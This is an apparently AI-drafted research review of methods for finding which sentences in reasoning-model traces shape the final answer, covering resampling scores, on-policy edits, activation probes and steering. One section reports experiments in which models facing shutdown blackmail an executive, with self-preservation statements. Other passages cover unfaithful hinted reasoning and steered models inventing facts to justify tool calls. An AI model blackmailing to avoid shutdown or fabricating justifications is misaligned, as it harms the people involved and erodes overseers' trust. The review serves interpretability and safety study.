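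An AI agent carried out this research and drafted the paper under human direction. The analysis also turned up a bug in ruptures, a software library for finding change points, that could affect similar work. The library silently replaces a user's own cost function with its default unless the code declares the function in a particular way. Here the default made little difference to the final estimates, but it did change how many segments the algorithm found.

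### What it costs

The first section put the cost of resampling an average trace in *Thought Anchors* at roughly 30 million tokens. That figure assumes that a continuation from a random point writes about half the trace again, or some 2,100 tokens:

144 sentences × 100 rollouts × 2,100 tokens ≈ 30 million tokens

All 20 traces would take about 600 million tokens. The token count grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has both more sentences to resample and more text to generate after each one. A single trace ten times as long would take 3 billion tokens.

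The dataset behind *Forking Fast* contains 1.77 billion tokens, with 200 samples per position for two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. Generating it was feasible only because the continuations were short, with a limit of 1,536 tokens for the reasoning model.

*Forking Fast* also offers a way to save tokens. Since the distribution is nearly flat between sharp changes, a statistical model can find the changes and average neighbouring positions within each flat stretch. For the reasoning model, which was resampled at every sentence, this smoothing made 30 samples about as accurate as 93 unsmoothed ones, but the gain had almost disappeared at 100 samples. Resampling only every few positions saves more, and the two methods together cut the token budget to an eighth with a small increase in error.

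The method saves the least resampling near sharp changes, where precision matters most. With 30 samples, the error near a sharp change rose from 0.07 when resampling every fourth token to 0.16 when resampling every sixteenth, at which point the method effectively missed the change. For the 21 questions with the largest changes, smoothing was slightly worse than the raw data. The error bars were also too narrow. On the questions used to develop the method, the 90% intervals contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time.

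A two-stage search is probably a more efficient way to find the decisive sentence. The first stage draws 30 rollouts at every eighth sentence, and the second draws 100 at each sentence in the interval where the answer distribution changed. If there is one such interval, an average trace needs about 3 million tokens, a tenth of what full resampling would use. The search will miss a change that reverses within eight sentences. Choosing the interval by its apparent change also exaggerates that change, so the second stage should include fresh rollouts at both ends of the interval.

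### How far the results generalise

*Thought Anchors* uses nearly 2,900 sentences from traces on ten problems. Sentences from the same trace share a problem and a history, so they are far from independent. The rarer sentence types have very few examples. Statements of the final answer make up 0.7% of sentences, or about 20. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary.

Besides selecting problems with mixed outcomes, they left out every sentence after the point where over 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. Those sentences must have importance scores near zero, so in a 144-sentence trace that reaches that point halfway through, including them would cut the average by about half. The published averages therefore cover only sentences written before the rollouts reached that level of agreement.

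Du and colleagues used a broader sample of 30 problems from each of six mathematics sets, with ten responses per problem, though mostly from Qwen3 models with the reasoning mode off. Consequential steps were relatively rare. Responses to easy problems often had none, while responses to AIME problems almost always had at least one.

They also sorted responses by how the chance of a correct answer changed during the response. With the reasoning mode on, that chance stayed confidently above one half from the first step to the last in 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do better because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

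The data support a weaker claim, that the model's success is predictable before the response begins. The model may still need to do the working, as with the long multiplication in the first section. Forcing it to answer at the start would show whether it does. The comparison also leaves out the 19% of reasoning-mode responses with more than 600 steps, which probably include many of the hardest cases.

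Their figures on wrong answers come closer to testing precommitment. With the reasoning mode on, 12.4% of incorrect responses were more likely than not to end in their particular wrong answer from the first step onward, compared with 1% to 3% with it off. The reasoning mode therefore made early commitment to an error more common, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning concentrates errors. But most wrong answers still developed during the trace.

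A sentence can score low even when the answer depends on its content. Macar and colleagues point out that the model may write the same idea again a few sentences after the replacement, and the answer then stays the same.

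## Correcting sentence scores for ideas that return and for artificial edits

When a deleted idea returns later in the trace, Bogdan and colleagues' counterfactual importance score understates how much the answer depends on it. In the previous section's example, 80% of rollouts were correct with a sentence and 30% without it, for a score of 0.58 nats. Suppose the idea returns in 70% of the rollouts that start with a different sentence, and those rollouts are also correct 80% of the time. Accuracy without the sentence then appears to be 65%, and the score falls to 0.06 nats.

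### Deleting an idea until it stays away

Macar and colleagues deal with this by deleting the idea repeatedly:

1. Delete the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, the idea has survived. Delete that sentence and everything after it, and let the model continue from there.
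4. Stop when nothing in the continuation passes the threshold, or after a maximum number of rounds.

An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. Suppose an experimenter deletes sentence 4 of the addition trace, where the model starts its check. The model repeats that the total is 160 and then writes "Let me verify that". The experimenter deletes that sentence too, and now the model answers 160 straight away. The check has a resilience of 1, and the answer depends on it, although the first deletion alone might have left the answer at 170.

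If an idea has the same chance r of returning in every round, its average resilience is r / (1 − r). A resilience of 1 means the idea returns half the time, and a resilience of 4 means it returns 80% of the time.

The count also depends on how much text is left. The threshold is the median similarity, which is loose enough that any later sentence may pass it by accident. If each one has a 2% chance of doing so, an idea will seem to return in 18% of continuations with 10 sentences left and 64% with 50 left. This alone will make early sentences look more resilient, so a fair comparison uses sentences at similar positions.

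Macar and colleagues call the stricter score counterfactual++ importance. It uses the same divergence as before, but counts a rollout as lacking the sentence only if the replacement and every sentence after it differ in meaning from the original sentence.

### Stated motives and plans

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to scenarios in which the model must choose an action. In the main one, adapted from work at Anthropic, the model is an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that the company is about to shut it down and finds compromising private information about the executive responsible. In some runs, it threatens to expose him.

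They tested four open reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Llama-based Nemotron model and a version of DeepSeek-R1. For each model they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. A judge sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

The new measures separated kinds of sentence that ordinary counterfactual importance scored about the same. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models, with a resilience of about 1 to 4. Their stricter importance score was only 0.001 to 0.003 nats, while sentences that formed a plan scored higher. Macar and colleagues suggest that the stated motive is mostly a rationalisation, and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage and planning to use it.

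They describe the self-preservation result as a null finding and don't claim that the models lack such a motive. The model still learns about the shutdown from the prompt, so a motive could influence its decision without appearing in the trace. The experiment tests only whether writing the motive down affects the decision.

The method itself partly produces the high score for plans. A run that ends in blackmail will nearly always mention the plan somewhere in its trace. If the experimenter keeps only rollouts in which the plan never appears again, few of them can end in blackmail, even if the original sentence had no effect. A motive isn't a necessary step in the same way, so the filter doesn't raise its score. The experimenter could instead redraw only the sentence that brings the idea back and accept whatever the model writes next, including a threat. That would show the effect of suppressing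 the idea, although repeated suppression pushes the model towards text it would rarely write.

### Divergence when nothing has changed

Sampling noise gives even an irrelevant sentence a positive score, as the previous section noted, and averaging over many sentences doesn't remove it. Suppose there are n rollouts with the sentence, m without it, and k possible outcomes. If every outcome is fairly common, a sentence with no effect scores on average about

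(k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m) nats

With two outcomes and 100 rollouts on each side, this is 0.01. If the true share is 50%, the shares in two such samples typically differ by about 7 points, and a shift from 50% to 57% gives a divergence of 0.01 nats.

| Rollouts with the sentence | Rollouts without it | Average score of an irrelevant sentence, two outcomes | Six outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
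| 100 | 30 | 0.022 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.055 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The scores of 0.001 to 0.003 reported for self-preservation are three to ten times lower than an irrelevant sentence should score with 100 rollouts and two outcomes, and the gap is even larger with six outcomes. There are at least two possible explanations. Nearly all the rollouts may have ended the same way, which would make many pairs of samples identical and bring the average well below 0.01. Or the calculation may have pooled the rollouts of many sentences. In either case, the experiment detected no effect, and a score of 0.003 is no evidence of a larger effect than 0.001. Taken literally, these scores would correspond to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points in an outcome that occurs half the time.

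The noise also makes plans look more important than motives. When an idea keeps returning, fewer rollouts are left without it, which inflates its score. With two possible outcomes, if 90 of 100 rollouts pass the filter for a motive and only ten pass for a plan, the plan will score about 0.04 nats higher even if neither sentence matters. Noise might also explain why ordinary importance was so uniform, since every category would then score near the same noise floor.

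The best evidence on self-preservation therefore comes from a separate test that doesn't rely on divergences. When Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation sentences into traces, the blackmail rate hardly changed.

An experimenter can measure the noise floor by pooling the two sets of outcomes, splitting them at random into groups of the original sizes, and recomputing the divergence, then repeating this a thousand times. The real score should be well above the scores from these random splits. The group sizes have to be the ones left after the filter, because the filter determines most of the noise.

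### A score with a sign

Advantage, the measure that Du and colleagues use, avoids the upward bias. Let V(s) be the probability that a run continued from the partial trace s ends in a chosen outcome. The advantage of step a is

A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

The chosen outcome can be the correct answer or the original trace's answer. An irrelevant step's estimated advantage averages zero because positive and negative errors cancel. Taking the absolute value brings the bias back. With 100 rollouts on each side and a true share of 50%, the absolute error averages about 5.6 percentage points.

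Unlike divergences, the advantages of all the steps also sum to the total change in value from the start of the trace to its end, because the value after one step is the value before the next.

V(s) includes the runs in which the model writes step a anyway, so advantage is smaller than the gap between runs with the step and runs without it. Du and colleagues prove that the two are related by

gap = A(s, a) / (1 − probability of writing a)

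In the example with 80% and 30%, suppose the model writes the sentence half the time. V(s) is then 55%, the advantage is 25 points and the gap is 50.

Advantage, like the unfiltered score in the previous section, is zero for a step that the model always writes, even if the answer depends on that step.

Small advantages are still hard to detect. Comparing 50 rollouts started before a step with 50 started after it reliably detects only changes of at least about 28 percentage points, and detecting a 10-point change takes 392 rollouts on each side. Du and colleagues split the rollouts into halves and checked whether the steps flagged in one half were flagged again in the other. Only 10% to 36% were when each step was tested separately, compared with 97% to 99% with their method of pooling neighbouring steps.

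Another solution is to pool similar sentences across traces. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and, for each cluster, averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions after its sentences. The average for a cluster that occurs 1,000 times has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

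Some results are close to that level of noise. "Okay, let's see" presumably has no effect on the decision, but it changed the rate by −1.6 points for one résumé and +2.0 for another. Remarks that the question is only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate for all eight résumés, by between 1 and 7.5 points, and that consistency is better evidence of an effect than any single figure.

### Replacements the model would have written itself

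Many experiments on reasoning traces insert text that the model did not write, such as a handwritten doubt or a planted mistake. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy, because the model would be unlikely to write that text at that point. An on-policy edit uses text that the model could plausibly have produced. To make one, they sample many possible next sentences from the model and keep those with the intended meaning.

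They tested both kinds in the blackmail scenario and a whistleblowing scenario. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, mentioned ethics or consequences, proposed an alternative, questioned the approach or suggested a pause. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context. They inserted each one at the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance, and a control with random positions gave similar results.

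Off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, while on-policy sentences changed them much more, in some cases reducing them to zero. In a presentation of the work, Macar and colleagues explain that the model corrects course after outside text is inserted, ignoring or overwriting it. Even sentences chosen by an agent that could see the model's token probabilities were less effective than resampled ones.

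They also had the text immediately around each insertion labelled, to see whether the model took any notice.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Ignored in blackmail scenario | Ignored in whistleblowing scenario | Ignored in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

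The model noticed most off-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario. It changed its plan after 62% to 65% of them, close to the 67% for resampled sentences. If the final outcomes differed far more between the two types, the model probably dropped many of the off-policy changes later in the trace. However, these rates have no baseline, and a model weighing its options may often change its plan within a sentence or two without any insertion.

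The resampled sentences may also have worked better because they were more specific. "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it, whereas a stock phrase such as "But I'm not sure" fits anywhere. Testing a handwritten sentence that makes the same objection to the same idea would show how much of the gap comes from the content.

In mathematics, the pattern partly reversed. The model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The evidence for the advantage of on-policy edits is therefore strongest for open-ended decisions, but most of the experiments in the earlier sections used mathematics.

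On-policy edits estimate what would have happened if the model had doubted itself at that point, so they are the relevant test of whether its own reasoning determines the answer. Off-policy edits show how the model responds to interference, and a model that overrides a planted mistake may still depend on the text it writes itself.

### Moving a biased trace to a neutral prompt

The same method can show how an influence on the answer spreads through a trace. In the experiment mentioned in the first section, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, along with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They then moved traces written under this hint to a prompt without it. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they kept more of the trace.

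1. Run each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and keep 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by at least 10 points.
2. For each question, pick one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.
3. Put the first sentence of that trace after the same question with the hint removed, and draw 100 rollouts. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

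The model wrote "wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so the hint seems to make it less likely to reconsider. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the same experiment, suggests that a hint might raise the chance of a sentence supporting the hinted answer from 5% to 10%, and that many such small changes could lead the model to that answer. It also reports tests that found no evidence that the hint works only by suppressing corrections.

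*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an outside check, reanalysed the published data. The source file's 47 questions included only 38 distinct ones, so the 40 questions may include a few repeats. On 28 distinct questions, the average share of the hinted answer rose from 30% with no transplanted text to 99% with the full trace.

If a trace is chosen because it ended in some answer, transplanting more of it will raise the share of that answer, since the last sentences usually state it. The rise to 99% is therefore not in itself evidence about hints. The outside check confirmed this by giving two smaller models either the hinted traces or traces that the 14-billion-parameter model had written without a hint and that ended in the correct answer. As more of the trace was transplanted, the share of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers that matched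 the trace's rose from 30% to 93% for the hinted traces and from 33% to 91% for the correct ones. The hint explains why the model wrote such a trace, and the transplant shows how much of the hint's effect the text can produce without the hint.

Qwen3-1.7B followed the transplanted traces less reliably, at 77% for hinted traces and 84% for correct ones. On seven of 35 questions, it favoured the correct answer from the start and almost never chose the hinted one, and even a full hinted trace led it to the hinted answer only about 15% of the time. On six others, its own rollouts leaned towards the hinted answer, and the correct trace similarly seldom led it to the correct one. A strong initial preference can therefore persist through a full trace that supports another answer, at least when another model wrote the trace.

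The gradual rise makes it hard to find a single decisive sentence in these traces, although one sentence clearly changed the outcome in the base-16 trace. If a trace has 30 sentences and raises the share of the hinted answer by 69 points, the average sentence contributes 2.3 points. That is too small to detect with 100 rollouts, and near the middle of the range its divergence is about 0.001 nats, as low as the scores for self-preservation. All 30 sentences could seem negligible in a trace that takes the answer from unlikely to near certain. A low score for every sentence therefore doesn't show that the trace has no effect, and the experimenter also needs the total change from start to end.

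Resampling with the hint still in the prompt measures something else. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge whether the writers of 100 personal anecdotes were in the wrong, and added a hint saying that an expert thought they were not. The model agreed with the expert's view 37% of the time without the hint and 95% with it. At least one step moved the outcome by more than 10 points in 58% of responses without the hint and 15% of responses with it. For most of these questions, the prompt with the hint had fixed the answer before the trace began. Traces written with the hint were about as long as those without it, so this could not be detected from their length.

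### What a reader can tell from the text

As noted in the previous section, language models do poorly at identifying the consequential steps in a trace, those that change the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues tested them on solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its reasoning mode off. The problems came from five mathematics sets, plus a sixth held out for testing. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential.

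Four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters acted as judges. Each received the question, the correct answer, the full solution and one step, and rated the step's advantage from −1 to 1. Du and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the same models, called critics, on the resampling results. They scored judges and critics by how well the ratings ranked consequential steps above the rest, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one. Because the resampling estimates are noisy, a realistic ceiling is about 0.6, the score they got by using half of the rollouts to predict the labels from the other half.

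The best judge scored 0.065 on the familiar sets and 0.08 on the new one. Larger judges did better, but only when asked for the advantage directly. When Du and colleagues asked instead for the probability of the final answer at each point and subtracted, judges of every size did no better than chance.

The critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions that ended in a wrong answer and only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones. Among the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, about equal to the ceiling. In correct solutions, only 8% to 16% were consequential, although the ceiling was 72%. Du and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from statements of the final answer, which are easy to spot and often consequential in wrong solutions.

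None of the readers was a person, and a stronger judge might do better. The post on nudged reasoning describes informal tests in which even frontier models often accepted the flawed logic of hinted traces on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Those tests measured whether models could spot bad arguments, not influential steps, but both sets of results suggest that a reader can learn little from a plausible trace about what determined its answer.

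Traces written with the reasoning mode on were harder still. Only about 0.5% of their steps were consequential, or two or three in a trace of 500. Critics trained on such traces scored 0.037 to 0.066 against a ceiling of about 0.3.

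## Checking revisions in the text against the model's internal activations

It is hard to tell from the text of a trace which steps matter, so several studies look at the model's activations. Suppose a model writes "wait" and reconsiders an option. If a probe's prediction of the final answer changes at the same point, the revision probably reflects a change inside the model. If the prediction doesn't change, the doubt may exist only in the text.

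### Training a probe on parts of traces

Boppana and colleagues trained probes on multiple-choice questions as follows:

1. Sample a complete trace for each question and note the final answer, right or wrong.
2. Record the model's activations at every token and every layer.
3. Cut the trace at a random point and train the probe to predict the final answer from the activations before the cut. Random cuts stop the probe from relying on the end of the trace, where the answer usually stands in the text.
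4. Train a separate probe for each layer.
5. On held-out questions, read the probe at every point in the trace. Each reading gives a probability for each of the four options.

They first tried the simplest kind of probe, a linear classifier that reads the activations at a single token. On DeepSeek-R1's traces it predicted the final answer 32% of the time, where chance is 25% to 28%. An attention probe, which reads all the tokens up to the cut, was right 88% of the time. In its simplest form, it gives token i the weight

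w_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

Here h_i is the activation vector at token i, and q is a vector that the probe learns in training. The probe averages the activations using these weights and classifies the average.

Boppana and colleagues attribute the gap to where the answer is stored. In the addition trace from the first section, the activations at "170" presumably carry the total, while those at "first" may not. A linear probe applied at "first" has little information about the total, but an attention probe can give "170" a large weight and keep using it for the rest of the trace.

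Part of the gap may come from the training settings, which were chosen for the attention probe and reused for the linear one. With a learning rate 100 times lower, the attention probe itself scored 25.5%. For a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, the probes failed on most layers, possibly because training was unstable. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

### What a successful probe may be reading

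A probe can predict the answer well before the model has settled on it. The first section described how a probe may pick up a number the model is about to write. Han and colleagues therefore distinguish when an answer becomes readable from what else is readable at the same position. An attention probe can also find the answer in the text itself once the model has written "so it must be B".

The prompt can also provide a lot of information about the outcome. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a mathematics problem. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe had a 0.84 chance of ranking a random success above a random failure. David concludes that the model assesses its own chance of success almost immediately.

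The model solved 85.1% of the 750 easy problems and 32.1% of the 750 hard ones. A classifier that used only this easy/hard label would score 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, so it detected something beyond the label, but that could still be difficulty, which also varies within each group. David also stopped every trace at 512 tokens, so success depended partly on whether the model could finish within that limit.

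Boppana and colleagues trained one probe on random labels to check that their probes weren't working out the answers themselves, and it scored 28%. But nothing can predict random labels on new questions, so the result would have been the same whether or not they were. A classifier that reads only the words of the prompt is a more useful control, because it shows how much of the score can be reached without the activations.

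To find out whether the model uses the information a probe finds, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Probe, forced answer and text monitor

*Reasoning Theater* compares three ways of predicting the final answer partway through a trace: the attention probe, the forced answer, and a monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the trace so far and names the option the model is leaning towards. Its instructions are not to solve the question and to return "N/A" if the text shows no clear preference.

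Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative if the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were undecided. In such a trace, the probe and the forced answer should be right from early on, while the monitor can't identify the answer until the text reveals it. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions rely mostly on recall, and on GPQA-Diamond.

To quantify this, they measured how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the trace and took the difference between the slopes. A value near 0 means that both accuracies rose at about the same rate.

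| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the slopes are per whole trace, as the size of the numbers suggests, the average slope is the total gain in accuracy. A value of 0.417 then means that the monitor's accuracy rose about 42 points more than the probe's between the start and the end of the trace. The measure ignores a constant lead, so it is 0 if the probe stays 10 points ahead of the monitor throughout. It also depends on how readily the monitor guesses. A monitor that guesses more readily would start with higher accuracy and gain less, which would make the same traces look less performative.

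The contrast between recall and harder reasoning is clear for R1. For gpt-oss-120b, the GPQA-Diamond figure is about half the MMLU-Redux figure, so on this measure its activations also indicated many of its answers to difficult questions before its text did. R1 also had some information about the GPQA-Diamond answers at the start of the trace, where the probe and the forced answer were both wrong on 40% of questions, compared with 56% for two independent random guesses.

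Boppana and colleagues trained their probes only on MMLU-Redux before using them on GPQA-Diamond. The probes still predicted R1's final answer 68% of the time, averaged over the whole trace, and further training on about 20 GPQA questions made no difference. For gpt-oss-120b, the average accuracy was 51%, so its lower curves on the harder questions may partly reflect poor probe transfer.

To study the effect of model size, they also probed four distilled versions of R1. Averaged over all positions in MMLU-Redux traces, the best probe's accuracy was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion, 73% for 32 billion and 88% for R1 itself, which has 671 billion. The smallest model's probe started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace, while R1's was accurate almost from the start. Larger models probably know more of the answers outright,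 but the distilled models are Qwen models trained on R1's output, so they differ from R1 in more than size.

In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the accuracy of forced answers fell in the second half of the trace, while the probe's accuracy rose. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model interrupted there may base its answer on the calculation it is in the middle of, as in the addition example.

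### Whether written revisions match changes in the probe

The monitor also marked every step at which the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. These traces had 2.0 revisions per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in R1's other traces. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

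In their abstract, Boppana and colleagues write that revisions occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. Their figures support a weaker claim, that revisions are about half as frequent in traces where the probe is confident throughout as in the other traces. Those other traces include every one in which the probe was below 90% at some point, even if it showed no large shift. Difficulty could again explain the association.

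The two revisions per 100 steps in the confident traces are the best candidates for empty rechecking, as in the "New World Order" example from the first section. In another trace, a revision matches a change in the probe's prediction. The question is what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe favoured option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its probability for B rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model brought up the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer.

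Boppana and colleagues then tested whether the two usually coincide. They defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability between consecutive steps, and looked for written revisions in the next ten steps.

- For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in windows without one. On GPQA-Diamond they were not.
- Looking for shifts after revisions, instead of the reverse, gave little or no difference for R1 on either set.
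- For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts and occurred in 35% of windows without one. On GPQA-Diamond the order reversed.

Changing the window or the threshold changed these results considerably, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent local relationship. Even the positive result for R1 is weaker than it looks, because a trace in which the probe never drops below 90% can't contain a 20-point shift. All the windows after a shift therefore come from the less confident traces, which have more revisions anyway. Comparing windows within the same trace would remove this effect.

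Written revisions may still reflect internal changes, despite the mixed results. An attention probe averages over everything written so far, so its prediction may lag behind an internal change, and the monitor may mark a revision a few steps away from where it began. At present, a probe gives better evidence of whether a whole trace contained real uncertainty than of whether a particular "wait" reflected any.

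### Stopping when the probe is confident

The probe's confidence was well calibrated for R1, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. An experimenter can therefore end the trace once the confidence passes a threshold and use the probe's prediction as the answer.

The abstract reports token savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. In the body of the paper, a threshold of 95% on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens, and a threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. Each kept 97% of the original accuracy, so a model that originally scored 90% would lose nearly 3 points.

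The savings on MMLU-Redux are large mostly because the model could answer so many questions at the start. Forced answers would be a natural alternative to the probe there, since they were right more often when the two disagreed early in R1's traces. The probe also requires four fixed options, so it can't produce a number or a proof.

### A decision made before the trace and one made at its end

Two studies of yes-or-no decisions disagree about whether the decision exists before the model starts to reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied whether a model calls a tool or replies without one. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied whether an assistant following a group conversation speaks up or stays silent. Both studies trained linear probes at several positions, including the last position before the reasoning.

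| | Calling a tool | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-4B, GLM-Z1-9B | Qwen3-8B |
| Probe score before the trace | Above 0.90 in all four tests, above 0.95 in three | 0.664 |
| Probe score during the trace | Dips at about 5%, then recovers | 0.64 to 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% |
| Probe score at the end | Close to 1 | 0.976 |

In the conversation study, a text-only classifier scored 0.631, so the activations before the trace added almost nothing. In the tool study, the predictions made before the trace and at its end matched more than 80% of the time.

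The tasks probably account for much of the difference. It is often obvious from the prompt whether the available tools fit a request, such as when someone asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume. Judging whether a group needs a correction or a missing fact is harder, and Qwen3-8B was poor at it even with reasoning.

The way the test sets were built may also have raised the tool probes' scores. One of the two benchmarks combines a set of requests that no available tool fits with a set of simple requests that one tool does fit, so a probe could score well by recognising which set a prompt came from. Mendi and Bent found this problem in their own data, where mixing ordinary conversation with specially constructed cases raised the probe's score before the trace began. When they compared only cases of the same kind, that score fell close to the text baseline. The main results of the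 tool study include no text baseline.

On multiple-choice questions, a probe could also score well by detecting a preference for an option letter rather than the answer itself. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses probes to predict yes-or-no answers from activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". It guards against this problem by shuffling which letter means yes.

Training also affects when a model decides. Models get a lot of training in tool use and presumably very little in when to interrupt a conversation. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give its decision directly, with no trace. A probe at the end of the prompt then scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline. The same model can therefore decide before writing anything if its training requires it. The result also shows that a linear probe at that position finds a decision when there is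 one, which makes the reasoning version's low score of 0.664 more convincing.

The readings from the middle of the trace are less reliable than those from its two ends. The last token of the prompt is the same in every run, but the token a quarter of the way through can be anything, and the linear probe failed on R1 under that condition. This could explain why the tool probes dipped just after the start and why the conversation probes stayed flat for three quarters of the trace. The model may have decided before the 75% point without a single-token probe detecting it. The 0.976 at the end is easier to explain, because by then the model has often written down what it will do.

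Mendi and Bent's other experiments show more directly that the trace affected the decision. When it should have stayed silent, the original model spoke up 98.9% of the time without reasoning and 23.2% of the time with it. Cutting the trace in half changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler changed 40.3%. Much of the effect of a cut therefore comes from disrupting the format, but keeping the real first half still changed 12.6 percentage points fewer decisions than using filler.

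### Pushing the decision from inside

Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested whether the early signal influences the decision. They subtracted the average activation before no-tool runs from the average before tool runs, which gives a direction v. They then added a multiple of it to the activations as the model ran:

h′ = h + αv

Steering with a positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. According to the abstract, steering changed 7% to 79% of decisions. The results below are for the strongest steering with reasoning on, with 100 examples per cell.

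| Model and benchmark | Dropped a tool call | Added a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect is specific to tool calls. But the intervention acted on every token of the run, not only those just before the trace. The experiment shows that the direction influences the decision, but not whether the signal before the trace determines it without intervention.

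The traces often justified the new decision. In the song example, the steered model called the volume tool and set the volume to 100. When another user wanted a salon in Pleasanton, the steered model treated the lack of a specified state as a problem, wrote almost three times as much and ended by asking for more details. Two judge models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared steered and ordinary runs. In 53 of the 58 Qwen3-4B runs on When2Call where steering added a tool call and the judges agreed, the model invented facts or user wishes to support the call.

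Despite appearances, this is probably not just rationalisation, because Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning than without. On When2Call, the strongest steering added a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning on and 29% with it off. If the trace only justified a decision already made, turning reasoning on should have made little difference. More likely, the steering shifted many small choices in the text, and the text then helped to shift the decision, as with the hints in the previous section.

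### Changing how often a model backtracks

Cheng and colleagues applied steering to backtracking. After each candidate answer, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the digit the model predicted. They then subtracted the average activation for low-confidence candidates from the average for high-confidence ones. The resulting directions were very similar across five question sets, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85.

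They then applied this direction to a single token at the end of a candidate answer. Steering towards high confidence lowered the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word, such as "wait" or "but", by 22 to 34 percentage points, and steering towards low confidence raised it by 36 to 42 points. A second direction, taken from the difference between final candidates and earlier ones, changed this probability about as much but barely affected the stated confidence. The model's confidence therefore seems to influence whether it backtracks, while the second direction may act mainly on the next word.

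To see how the push affected whole traces, Cheng and colleagues applied it to every new token as the models continued from a candidate answer partway through a trace.

| Average over three models | Towards high confidence | Towards low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Further candidate answers | −4.18 | +4.75 |
| Remaining length in tokens | −1,323 | +2,511 |

Accuracy hardly changed, partly because they chose a steering strength that kept it stable. We would also expect little change because most traces state only one distinct answer, so the candidates added or removed were mostly repeats.

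Steering from the start of the trace was riskier. Even weak steering shortened traces by 8% to 20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo 3 32B fell from 80.8% to 75.8% on AIME 2026, though this is a difference of six traces out of 120 (four for each of 30 problems). When steering began after 5,000 tokens, average accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.4 points, and traces were 3% to 10% shorter. Cheng and colleagues suggest that extra confidence is harmful early on, when backtracking can still correct the choice of method.

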